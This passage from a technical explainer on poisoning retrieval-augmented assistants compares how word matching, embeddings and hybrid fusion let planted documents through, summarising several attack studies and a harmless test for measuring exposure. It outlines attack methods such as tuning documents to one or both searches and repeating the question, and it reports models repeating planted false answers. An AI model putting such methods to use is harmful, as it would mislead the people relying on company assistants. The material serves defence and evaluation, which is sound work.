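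| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are the two models not built on large language models. HotpotQA's collection has 5.2 million documents, so the 50 planted ones made up about one in 105,000.

Contriever did worst partly because it ranks by dot product instead of cosine similarity, so longer vectors score higher. In the two-number example from the start, the policy's vector is (0.80, 0.60) and the question's is (1, 0). Doubling the policy's vector to (1.60, 1.20) would keep its direction, so its cosine would stay at 0.80, but its dot product would rise to 1.60, above the note's 0.96. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this advantage, but a model trained to use dot products may then rank less well.

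GTE resisted every attack, but outsiders can't say why because its developers haven't published how they trained it. Li and colleagues gave another model two of the properties they suspected were responsible, but neither made it consistently more stable when questions were reworded. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models seem to be less vulnerable. On HotpotQA, exposure fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest.

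Documents tuned for one embedding model almost never worked on another, with exposure below 1% for every pairing of the eight models, even when the target was Contriever. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses is therefore much worse off, although Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first train an imitation of the target. This fits Chang and colleagues' earlier finding that natural queries nearly always retrieved hostile text when it was tuned and never when it wasn't.

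In their tests, Li and colleagues planted strings of unrelated word fragments in several languages. GTE's score of zero shows that these strings failed against it, but not whether a fluent false document like the 90-day note would fail too, since such a document is close to the question without any tuning.

### Mixing scores

One way to combine the two searches is to add their scores, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

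combined score = w × embedding score + (1 − w) × BM25 score

The scores need a common scale first, because a cosine can't exceed 1 while a BM25 score can easily reach 18. Min-max scaling, a common method, subtracts the lowest score in a list from each score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The best document in each list then gets a score of 1 and the worst gets 0.

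Suppose the policy uses "travel" and "reimbursement" three times each and the note uses each once. In the index of 10,000 documents, this gave BM25 scores of 18.0 for the policy and 11.5 for the note. Suppose also that someone has planted a page that is tuned to the embedding model and contains neither word. The cosines are invented, as before.

| Document | Cosine | BM25 | Scaled cosine | Scaled BM25 | Combined, w = 0.7 | Combined, w = 0.3 |
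|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved policy | 0.80 | 18.0 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Unreviewed note | 0.96 | 11.5 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Tuned page | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Parking page | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, embeddings alone would give the model the tuned page and the note, and leave out the policy. Mixing the two searches replaces the tuned page with the policy at either weight. The note stays because it is about travel reimbursement and ranks high in both searches. The weight only affects whether the note or the policy comes first.

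Min-max scaling makes each document's score depend on the other scores in the list. If another document scored 24 on BM25, the policy's scaled BM25 score would drop from 1.00 to 0.75 even though nobody had changed the policy.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem of scale by ignoring scores and using only positions. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) introduced the method. A document receives 1 / (60 + its position) for each list it appears in and nothing for lists it is missing from, and the engine adds up the results.

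| Position in one list | Position in the other | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Absent | 0.0164 |
| 61st | 61st | 0.0165 |
| 20th | 20th | 0.0250 |
| 1st | 50th | 0.0255 |
| 1st | 1st | 0.0328 |

A document that comes first in one list and is absent from the other ranks below every document in the top 61 of both. This keeps out text tuned only to embeddings, as long as enough other documents appear in both lists to fill the top-k. The travel store has only two documents on reimbursement, so with k = 5 the tuned page would still reach the model. A document also needs little support from the second list, since a page that comes first for embeddings and 50th for words beats one that comes 20th in both (fourth row).

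The same rule also penalises good documents. The approved policy shares no words with the question about a train ticket, so it appears only in the embedding list. The fusion formula can't distinguish it from a planted page that also appears only there.

The constant of 60 reduces the effect of a high position in a single list. Cormack and colleagues chose it in a pilot test that combined 30 rankings, and found that quality hardly changed for any constant between 10 and 100. The choice of constant can matter more for a planted document. With a constant of 10, a document that ranks first in one list and is absent from the other scores 0.0909, more than the 0.0667 for one that ranks 20th in both. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, disagreed with Cormack and colleagues and found the method sensitive to its parameters. They also found that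 score mixing gave better results and needed only a small set of example questions to set its weight.

Ignoring scores also discards information that separates the policy from the note. In the mixing example, the policy ranks third by embeddings and first by word matching, while the note ranks second in both. Their combined scores both round to 0.0323, and the policy leads only in the sixth decimal place, although its BM25 score is more than 50% higher than the note's.

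### What combining does to ordinary results

A defence that makes ordinary answers worse may do more harm than the attacks it prevents. Researchers commonly measure ranking quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) compared BM25, embeddings and combinations of the two on seven public collections. On all seven, combining them with w = 0.7 gave a higher average nDCG@10 than embeddings alone, by 0.008 to 0.051.

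Mixing word matching with embeddings made rankings worse for many questions, which the averages don't show. Depending on the collection, mixing ranked relevant documents lower than embeddings alone did for 8% to 21% of questions and higher for 12% to 72%. It still made some rankings worse with larger and newer embedding models. The order matters less if an agent reads all of the top-k documents, and mixing reduced the number of relevant documents in the first ten for only 1% to 7% of questions.

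Reciprocal rank fusion did worse than embeddings alone on five of the seven collections and better on the two where BM25 and embeddings were about equally good. On a collection of Covid research papers, it raised nDCG@10 from 0.666 to 0.801, while mixing at w = 0.7 reached 0.717.

The questions most at risk are those for which only BM25 puts a relevant document in its first ten results. They made up at most 7% of the questions in any collection, but mixing at w = 0.7 gave a worse ranking than BM25 for 87% to 95% of them. In a company store, questions that quote an error code or a form number may well fall into this group. A program can recognise a code by its format, so the system could send these questions to BM25 alone.

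How much BM25 contributes depends on the collection. On 13 collections, Li and colleagues measured an average nDCG@10 of 0.420 for BM25 and 0.649 for Qwen3, the best embedding model. These averages probably overstate the gap, because their BM25 scored only 0.529 on the Covid papers, where Chauhan and Agarwal's standard version scored 0.656. Still, their BM25 beat all eight embedding models on one collection of arguments. BM25 also clearly beat a small embedding model on the simulated company documents described earlier.

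Search products combine the lists in different ways. Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed their documentation in September 2026 and found that Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search either recommend reciprocal rank fusion or offer no other method. OpenSearch by default scales the scores and averages them, which is mixing with w = 0.5. Weaviate switched from rank fusion to score mixing after internal tests. Moving a store from one product to another can therefore change which documents reach the model, even if the documents and the embedding model stay the same.

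### Does a combination stop planted documents?

The most direct test is *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), which combined scores using min-max scaling. Each attack planted two documents for one target question and counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. The pair also counted as hidden if ordinary queries retrieved it less than 30% of the time, a limit Thornton calls deliberately generous.

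| Pair tuned to | Search | Collection | Trials | Both retrieved | Retrieved and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embeddings alone | 67,941 security posts | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid, w = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 67,941 security posts | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid, w = 0.7 | 2,000 security posts | 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid, w = 0.5 | 2,000 security posts | 25 | 100% | 36% |
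| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid, w = 0.3 | 2,000 security posts | 25 | 100% | 44% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid, w = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 2,000 Wikipedia articles | 25 | 100% | 0% |

Adding BM25 made a large difference on the security posts against text tuned only to embeddings. Thornton's explanation, which matches the mixing example above, is that the tuned documents were close to the question in meaning but shared too few of its words. Zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The count of pairs also leaves out trials where only one document got through, and embeddings alone returned at least one of the two in 72% of trials.

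Attackers who tuned their documents for both searches got every pair retrieved, compared with 38% for embeddings alone. The share that was retrieved and also stayed hidden rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%. Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks considerably harder, but that conclusion rests on comparing the 38% for all retrieved pairs with the 20% to 44% for pairs that also stayed hidden. Hybrid retrieval does require more work from attackers, but these figures don't show that it lowers the success rate of those who do that work.

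Part of that rise may come from the smaller collection. The second test used 2,000 posts instead of 67,941, so the planted pairs had far fewer good documents to outrank. The Wikipedia result supports this explanation. Documents tuned only to embeddings got through hybrid retrieval in all 25 Wikipedia trials, probably because few of the 2,000 articles dealt with the attack's subject. These planted documents also appeared for nearly every ordinary query, which would make them easier to notice.

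Giving BM25 more weight helped the attacks tuned to both searches stay hidden. Hybrid retrieval returned these pairs at every weight, but the number that stayed hidden rose from 5 of 25 at w = 0.7 to 9 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.3. This is probably because BM25 scores a document zero for queries that share no words with it, which keeps it out of unrelated results. The counts are small, but they conflict with Thornton's advice to keep w at 0.5 or below. A weight of 0.7 blocked the embedding-only attacks as well as lower weights did, left fewer of the others hidden, and falls within the range that Chauhan and Agarwal found best for ordinary results on most collections.

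Thornton, the study's only author, did not measure how the weights affected ordinary search quality. A smaller test, on 156,777 documents from a security company, supports Li and colleagues' finding that knowing the target helps an attacker. Three attacks built with the company's own embedding model all ranked first or second, while three built for other collections and a different embedding model all failed.

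### Rewrites that keep the original words

*RAGuard* seems at first to show that BM25 alone is the safest choice. The study used a language model to rewrite correct passages to include an invented fact, a reversed fact or faulty reasoning. It counted an attack as successful if the rewrite ranked above the correct passage and misled the model that wrote the answer. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and cover only questions for which the search retrieved a planted passage.

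| Share of passages poisoned | Questions counted | Successes with embeddings | Successes with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 0 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 0 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 0 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 2 (1.1%) |

BM25 scores the rewrites almost the same as the originals because they kept most of the original words. Some rewrites added sentences, and the extra length may have ranked them just below the original. That isn't much protection, because a planted rewrite could just as easily be shorter. Two versions with nearly equal scores are also likely to reach the top five together, so the model would have to choose between them.

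BM25 also found the correct passage in its first five results for only 7% of questions, compared with 26% to 28% for embeddings. The researchers present the result as a limit on what their planted texts could test, not as a defence. They expect an attacker targeting a hybrid system to write text aimed at both searches, as in Thornton's second test.

### Chunking and reranking

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the candidates. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it runs only on the chunks that the first search returns. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether published attacks survive reranking. They used three question sets and six language models, and counted an attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's answer.

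Three earlier attacks succeeded in 84% to 96% of cases without chunking or reranking, and in 12% to 37% with both. The researchers then used openly available models similar to the target's to build an attack designed for the whole sequence of steps, which succeeded in 89% to 96% of cases. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o answered 45% of questions correctly with a clean collection, 38% to 42% under the earlier attacks, and 14% under the new one.

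Chunking weakened the earlier attacks because it split up documents tuned as a whole. With chunks of 128 characters, the best-matching chunk of a typical planted document kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. But those chunks hold only about 20 words, and the longest ones tested, at 512 characters, hold about 85. Chunks of 300 words would split fewer planted documents. The 90-day note is six words long, so it would fit in a single chunk at any of these sizes.

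The comparison adds chunking and reranking at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Rerankers tend to score passages higher when they make sense alone and answer the question directly. This helps filter out garbled text, but a short, clear statement of the wrong deadline also tends to rank high.

In a variant called late chunking, the embedding model processes the whole document before the system splits it, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, this lowered even the new attack's success rate, from 80–86% to 70–77%. With 512-character chunks, the rate was around 90% with or without late chunking.

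A reranker also makes the choice of first search method matter less for ordinary results. Chauhan and Agarwal found that, after reranking, mixing BM25 with embeddings changed nDCG@10 by at most 0.011 compared with embeddings alone, except where BM25 and embeddings were about equally good.

### Which method suits which documents

The table summarises how each choice treats different kinds of document. Its entries for planted documents assume that the store admitted them.

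| Document | Word matching | Embeddings | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved page that uses different words from the question | Often missed | Usually found | Usually found, but may rank lower |
| Approved page that contains an exact code from the question | Found | May be missed | Found if BM25 has enough weight |
| Planted text tuned only to the embedding model | Rarely retrieved | Depends heavily on the model | Rarely retrieved if enough good documents compete |
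| Planted text tuned to both searches | Probably retrieved | Probably retrieved | Retrieved in all of Thornton's trials |
| Fluent false note on the subject | Retrieved | Retrieved | Retrieved |

Word matching alone suits a document store whose users quote codes, form numbers and official terms, and it makes a wrong result easy to explain. Embeddings alone are reasonable when people ask in their own words and only trusted staff can add documents. If outsiders can add text, as they can to a mailbox or a set of support tickets, a combination is better because it excludes some documents that exploit only one of the two search methods. Score mixing with w between 0.6 and 0.7 is a sensible starting point, which the company should then adjust using its own questions. It should also choose an embedding model that has done well in poisoning tests.

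None of these choices keeps out a document that matches the question in both words and meaning, as the 90-day note does. Sung and colleagues tested one question at a time. For each question, they planted five documents that were built around it and contained injected instructions. Hybrid retrieval put at least one of the five in the top ten results for 91% of questions in one collection and for every question in the other.

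Only a filter on approval would remove the note. As with champion lists, the filter has to run before each search selects its best chunks, or unreviewed chunks could take most of the places in the results. It also has to cover both searches, because if the company filters only the embedding search, the note can still reach the model through BM25.

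## Testing how often planted documents are retrieved

A company can measure how often its search retrieves planted documents by adding harmless ones to a copy of its index and running real questions against it. This gives the probability that the search retrieves a document once it is in the index, which is the middle factor in the chain from admission to harm.

### Setting up the test

1. Copy the index to a separate system that no live assistant can reach. Keep the same chunking, embedding model, shortcuts, filters and reranker.
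2. Draw a few hundred queries at random from the search logs. Include queries that agents wrote, because agents often reword a user's question before they search, as Chang and colleagues observed.
3. Ask someone who knows the subject to list the documents that answer each query. Then run the queries and save the results.
4. Add the test documents. Each one has a mark in a field that the search doesn't score, and none makes a claim that anyone could act on. A test document about travel reimbursement, for example, needn't give a deadline.
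5. Rebuild the index, run the same queries again and compare the results.
6. Delete the copy.

Each test document needs the same provenance as a real document from the source it imitates. A test document that imitates a staff wiki page should have no approver and a low authority score, or the test will bypass the approval filter.

Harmless text is a reasonable substitute for hostile text in retrieval tests. Sung and colleagues compared planted documents containing injected instructions with ones containing neutral passages of the same length. With BM25, the choice of text changed nDCG@10 by at most 0.0004. With their hybrid search, the instructions lowered it by 0.011 more than the neutral text on one collection and by 0.037 more on another. A test with harmless text may therefore slightly understate the damage in a system that uses embeddings.

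Rebuilding the index matters because changing a document also changes where it ranks. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that alter a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. Earlier studies had given the altered text straight to the model. When Yin and colleagues put the altered descriptions back into the index and searched again, about 20% dropped out of the top ten.

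### What to measure

Exposure is the share of queries with at least one test document in the top-k. Lost evidence is the fall in the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top-k. Both are needed because a filter that returned nothing would have zero exposure but would also remove every correct document. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) uses the same two measures to judge defences.

The third measure, nDCG@10, takes account of position. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) sets out the calculation. Each of the first ten results contributes

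(2^rel − 1) / log2(position + 1)

where rel is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for any other, or a higher number if the assessors graded relevance. The engineer adds up the contributions and divides by the total for the best possible order. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, chose nDCG@10 for their widely used set of test collections because it works with both kinds of relevance judgment.

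If the approved travel policy is the only correct document for a query, the score depends only on its position.

| Documents ranked above the policy | nDCG@10 | Policy in the top five? | Policy in the top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.36 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | No | No |

Five test documents ranked above the policy cut the score by almost two thirds. An assistant still receives the policy if it reads the top ten results, but not if it reads only the top five. The company should therefore measure exposure and lost evidence at the same k, the number of results retrieved, that its assistant uses.

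All these figures depend on the list of correct documents, which is rarely complete. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had never judged many of the documents that embedding models retrieved from a Covid collection, and that the models' scores rose significantly once those documents were judged. When the list is incomplete, a search can seem to have missed the evidence when it has found a correct document that isn't listed.

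### Five documents among 5,000

Sung and colleagues applied these measures to 623 queries from two BEIR collections. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries, each a claim to check. NFCorpus has 3,633 medical documents and 323 queries, most only a few words long.

They compared BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA), and a hybrid that merged the rankings from both using reciprocal rank fusion. LSA is an older embedding method, which they used to reduce each document to 64 numbers. They also tested BGE-small, a modern embedding model with 33 million parameters. For each query, they planted five documents that contained the full query and an injected instruction. Each search excluded the documents planted for other queries.

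| Collection and search | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, planted | Exposure | Queries with a correct document in the top ten, clean and planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 100% | 80.0%, 74.0% |
| SciFact, LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 100% | 45.3%, 36.7% |
| SciFact, hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 100% | 66.3%, 54.7% |
| SciFact, BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 100% | Not reported |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 87.6% | 67.8%, 61.9% |
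| NFCorpus, LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 82.4% | 56.3%, 49.8% |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 91.0% | 62.2%, 55.1% |
| NFCorpus, BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 98.8% | Not reported |

Most of the fall in nDCG@10 on SciFact came from correct documents moving down within the top ten. SciFact has an average of 1.1 correct documents per query, so the travel calculation roughly applies. Moving one correct document from first place to sixth leaves 36% of the score, and the hybrid kept 39% of its score. The share of queries with a correct document in the top ten fell by only 11.6 percentage points. An assistant that reads five results would probably miss correct documents far more often, because the five planted documents could take all five places.

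Sung and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of queries that return a correct document and no planted one. For the hybrid, this share fell from 66.3% to zero on SciFact and from 62.2% to 0.6% on NFCorpus. They warn against treating these results as the chance of a wrong answer, because more than half of the queries on each collection returned both correct and planted documents.

### Why the planted share of the index misleads

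Five documents are 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus. If a search picked ten SciFact documents at random, it would include a planted one about 1% of the time. Exposure was 100% because a search compares documents with the query, and nearly all of SciFact's 5,183 abstracts are about something else. The planted documents competed mainly with the one or two abstracts that answered the query.

Exposure was lower in all four searches on NFCorpus, which averages 38.2 relevant documents per query. The extra competition from these documents may not be the whole reason, because the two collections also differ in other ways, such as query length.

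In another version of the test, Sung and colleagues added the planted documents for every query to the collection at once. These made up 22% of SciFact (1,500 documents) and 31% of NFCorpus (1,615 documents). The planted share was more than 200 times as large as in the five-document test, yet the hybrid's nDCG@10 fell only from 0.183 to 0.138 on SciFact and from 0.160 to 0.138 on NFCorpus. The planted share alone would therefore understate the effect of the five-document test and exaggerate the difference between the two tests.

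In the larger test, documents planted for one query also appeared in the results for others. With LSA on NFCorpus, 80.5% of queries returned a document planted for that query, but 96.6% returned a planted document of some kind. On average, 7.2 of the first ten results were planted. A company should therefore count every test document in the results, including those planted for other queries.

### Sharing only part of the question

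In the tests so far, whoever wrote the planted documents knew the exact question. Sung and colleagues also tried including only two or four of the query's words, chosen at random. They chose from distinct words of at least three characters, excluding very common words and any that didn't appear in the clean collection. The table gives the hybrid's exposure with five planted documents per query.

| Queries | Average number of countable words | Two words: share of query, exposure | Four words: share of query, exposure |
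|---|---|---|---|
| 162 long SciFact queries | 10.6 | 19.9%, 39.5% | 39.7%, 89.5% |
| All 300 SciFact queries | 8.3 | 27.8%, 50.7% | 55.3%, 94.0% |
| All 323 NFCorpus queries | 2.5 | 80.5%, 84.8% | 97.4%, 90.1% |

The long queries, which have at least eight countable words, give the clearest evidence. Covering about a fifth of the words produced 39.5% exposure, and doubling that share more than doubled the exposure. For 57.6% of the NFCorpus queries, two words covered every countable word, so the NFCorpus row doesn't show that two words are nearly always enough.

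Company searches are often short. Any document about travel reimbursement, planted or not, contains every word of the query "travel reimbursement", even if its author didn't anticipate that query. A company should report results for short and long queries separately, because the same test document contains a much larger share of the words in a short query.

### A filter for documents that repeat the question

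If planted documents rank well because they repeat the question, a filter could reject documents that repeat too much of it. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that scores each document by the share of the query's words it contains, with each word weighted by its BM25 rarity. The filter works down a list of 50 candidates, rejecting any that score at or above a chosen threshold, until ten have passed.

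Suppose the query is "travel reimbursement rules" and the 10,000-document index from earlier gives "travel" a weight of 4.60, "reimbursement" 6.86 and "rules" 0.69. An approved page with all three words covers 100% of the query. The 90-day note, which lacks "rules", covers 94.3% (11.46 out of 12.15). At a threshold of 95%, the filter would reject the approved page and keep the note.

The measured results show the same problem on a larger scale. The table gives the hybrid's results for two of the six thresholds.

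| Collection | Threshold | Clean nDCG@10, no filter | Clean nDCG@10, with filter | Exposure, full query repeated | Exposure, four words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.95 | 0.465 | 0.440 | 0% | 78.0% |
| SciFact | 0.40 | 0.465 | 0.082 | 0% | 5.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0% | 22.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.065 | 0% | 0.3% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every document that repeated the full query. Sung and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the rule matches how they built those documents. The filter did little harm to the ranking on SciFact, since a correct abstract rarely contains every word of a 12-word claim. On NFCorpus, it halved clean nDCG@10 from 0.267 to 0.134, probably because good documents often contain both words of a two-word query. This was a larger drop than the planted documents caused, as the same search scored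 0.160 with five of them in the index and no filter.

Lowering the threshold to 0.40 stopped most of the four-word documents but made the search nearly useless. No threshold worked well on both collections. A company considering such a filter should first run it on a clean index and count how many approved documents it rejects.

Zhou and colleagues used a trained filter to reduce exposure on SciFact with much less harm to retrieval quality. The filter combines a document's relevance, signs that someone has manipulated it for search, and the likelihood that it contains an instruction. In their hybrid search, exposure fell from 91.6% to 15.1%, and clean nDCG@10 fell by only 0.0013. A filter that used only the signs of manipulation reached similar exposure but lowered nDCG@10 by 0.111, averaged over three search methods.

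All four types of planted page in the test had also appeared during the filter's development, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have in use. The filter also relies partly on instruction-like wording, which the 90-day note doesn't have.

Reranking for diversity did not reduce exposure. Sung and colleagues used a standard method that picks the most relevant document first, then favours documents that differ from those already chosen. Exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus, while nDCG@10 on SciFact rose from 0.183 to 0.234. Both results make sense if the method drops near-copies of a planted document but keeps the one that ranks first.

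### Why studies disagree about hybrid retrieval

The hybrid search Thornton tested kept out every pair of documents tuned only to embeddings, while Sung and colleagues' hybrid returned planted documents for nearly every query. The main difference is the planted text. Sung and colleagues' documents contained the whole question and ranked high in both searches the hybrid combines. Thornton's documents ranked high in both searches only when they were tuned to both.

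Thornton counted a success only when both documents of a pair reached the top five, while Sung and colleagues counted one when at least one of five documents reached the top ten.

Sung and colleagues' hybrid also retrieved poorly before they planted any documents. It scored 0.465 on SciFact, compared with 0.662 for BM25 alone, because half of its input came from LSA, which scored 0.295. *MuninAI* (2026) also used reciprocal rank fusion on SciFact, but combined BM25 with an embedding model stronger than LSA and scored 0.621. LSA's weakness doesn't explain the hybrid's exposure, however, since BM25 and BGE-small each had 100% exposure on SciFact without fusion.

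### Why repeating the question worked here and not elsewhere

Chang and colleagues found that repeating the question in a planted document often did little to get it retrieved. They planted one document per query and searched with embeddings alone. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the planted document reached the top five only about 20% of the time. The rest of each document was an instruction unrelated to the subject, which pulled the document's vector away from the question. This doesn't happen with BM25, because extra text lengthens a document but leaves the matching words in place.

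The effect of repeating the question also depends on the rest of the text. In another of Chang and colleagues' tests, the planted text was a false answer to the question. Putting the question in front raised the share of queries for which this text reached the top five from 56% to 99% on Natural Questions and from 46% to 97% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the share was 100% either way. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of fact-checking systems, found a smaller gain, from 77% to 92%, with up to five passages planted on the subject of each claim.

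BGE-small, also an embedding model, returned Sung and colleagues' documents for nearly every query, even with an unrelated instruction attached. Sung and colleagues planted five documents instead of one, looked at ten results instead of five, and used small collections. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

The table sets the main results side by side.

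| Study | Documents in collection | Planted | Search | Planted text | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues | 5,183 | 5 per query | Hybrid | Full question and an unrelated instruction | One in top 10 | 100% |
| Thornton | 67,941 | 2 per query | Hybrid | Tuned to embeddings | Both in top 5 | 0% |
| Thornton | 2,000 | 2 per query | Hybrid | Tuned to both searches | Both in top 5 | 100% |
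| Chang and colleagues | 8,674 | 1 per query | Embeddings | Full question and an unrelated instruction | In top 5 | About 20% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2.7 million | 1 per query | Embeddings | Full question and a false answer | In top 5 | 99% |

Collection size has only a small effect on how often planted passages are retrieved. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the share of queries with a planted passage in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2% as the collection grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million. Adding documents helps more when they are relevant to the question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often as the collection gained more texts relevant to the test questions.

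To measure how much competition a planted document faces, Chang and colleagues take the similarity score of the fifth-ranked document in the clean index for each query. A planted document has to beat roughly that score to enter the top five. On MS MARCO, the score averaged 0.75 when their tuned documents got in and 0.82 when they didn't. A company can compute it for its own queries and look first at the lowest-scoring ones, which may need more approved pages.

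When each planted document contains the full question, the number of documents affects displacement more than exposure. In Sung and colleagues' test, the hybrid's exposure was already 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus with one document per query. Increasing the number to five lowered nDCG@10 on SciFact from 0.328 to 0.183.

Li and colleagues found that exposure to text tuned to embeddings depends heavily on the embedding model. The choice of model protects much less against text that is simply about the question. A company should therefore test at least two kinds of document, some that share the question's words and some that cover its subject in other words. The 90-day note is the first kind for some questions and the second for others.

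### Reading a result

If a company runs 300 queries and no test document reaches the top-k, it can be 95% confident that the true exposure is below about 1%, but only for similar queries and documents in the same index. Testing four versions of a document on each query produces 1,200 outcomes, but they aren't independent, because a query that is easy to target is likely to be easy for all four versions. Zhou and colleagues had 1,200 such outcomes from 300 queries and based their margin of error on the 300 queries. They measured a reduction in hybrid exposure of 76.5 percentage points, with a deliberately cautious range of 61 to 92.

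A filter's low exposure figure means little without the rate at which it rejects good documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and found that 12 omitted this rate for the setting they used. The rate can also change between tuning and use. Zhou and colleagues set their filter to reject at most 0.5% of clean results, but on new queries it rejected 0.59% to 0.65%.

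A filter can also pass a test because all the test documents share an obvious feature. Kumar and Sahaym reused the planted passages from an earlier attack, in which each passage began with its target question. A simple check for the repeated question caught every one. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, searches still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the check missed 88% of them.

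The result applies only to the steps the test included. Sung and colleagues, for example, didn't test a trained reranker. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that adding one made existing attacks much less successful. In Yin and colleagues' product searches, however, a language model used as a reranker moved altered descriptions up the list. A company has to run the test again after adding or replacing a reranker, or after changing the chunk size or the embedding model.

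A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass. If one harmless, unapproved document reaches the model when it shouldn't, the company has found a route that a planted document could also take. A pass is not evidence that the index was free of planted documents before the test began. Any that were already there are unmarked, so they count as ordinary documents in both sets of results, and someone may have listed one as a correct answer.

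## Limiting the harm from a retrieved document and removing it

Some planted documents will get past every check on admission and ranking. The harm they do depends on how often models repeat their content, what an agent has permission to do, and how quickly the company can find and remove them.

### How often models repeat a planted document

Later studies usually compare their results with those of PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. The attacker had no access to the embedding model. With Google's PaLM 2, a system that read the five best matches gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. Across all the models, the rates for this kind of attacker ranged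 from 88% to 99%. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

The attacker planted five texts, and the model read five results. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the results, so the model rarely saw a correct document. The attack succeeded less often when the model read more than five results, because the extra ones were clean texts. Texts that reached the top five without making a false claim produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time.

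Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, showed that an attacker doesn't need a majority. With one planted text per question, their CorruptRAG attack produced the attacker's answer for 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 48% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one text. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released between 2023 and mid-2024. CorruptRAG's rates are far above the 16% He measured with one planted passage on building rules, so the planted text itself matters a great deal.

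Simple defences did little against the CorruptRAG attack. Its success rate stayed about the same when the model read 30 results instead of 5. Adding correct texts cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of texts with injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, and it raised false alarms 20% of the time.

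Thornton tested newer models in 2026 on 15 scenarios each. He put two planted documents and five ordinary ones directly into the model's input, so the rates don't measure retrieval.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Answer judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 4 Instruct | 93.3% | 93.3% |

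Each scenario is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the first four models differ by at most two scenarios in the "succeeded" column. Only Llama 4 clearly differs from the rest. Thornton counted successes by matching patterns and overlapping words, so an answer that quotes bad advice to warn against it can count as a success. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nine successes but only one answer that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated unsafe.

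The scenarios involved harmful advice, such as how to get around a login check, which models may refuse to give because of their safety training. A wrong travel deadline wouldn't trigger such a refusal, so these rates may understate how often models would repeat one.

### Answering from each document separately

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a defence that compares what the documents say before the model combines them:

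1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document alone. The system drops any document that doesn't contain an answer.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
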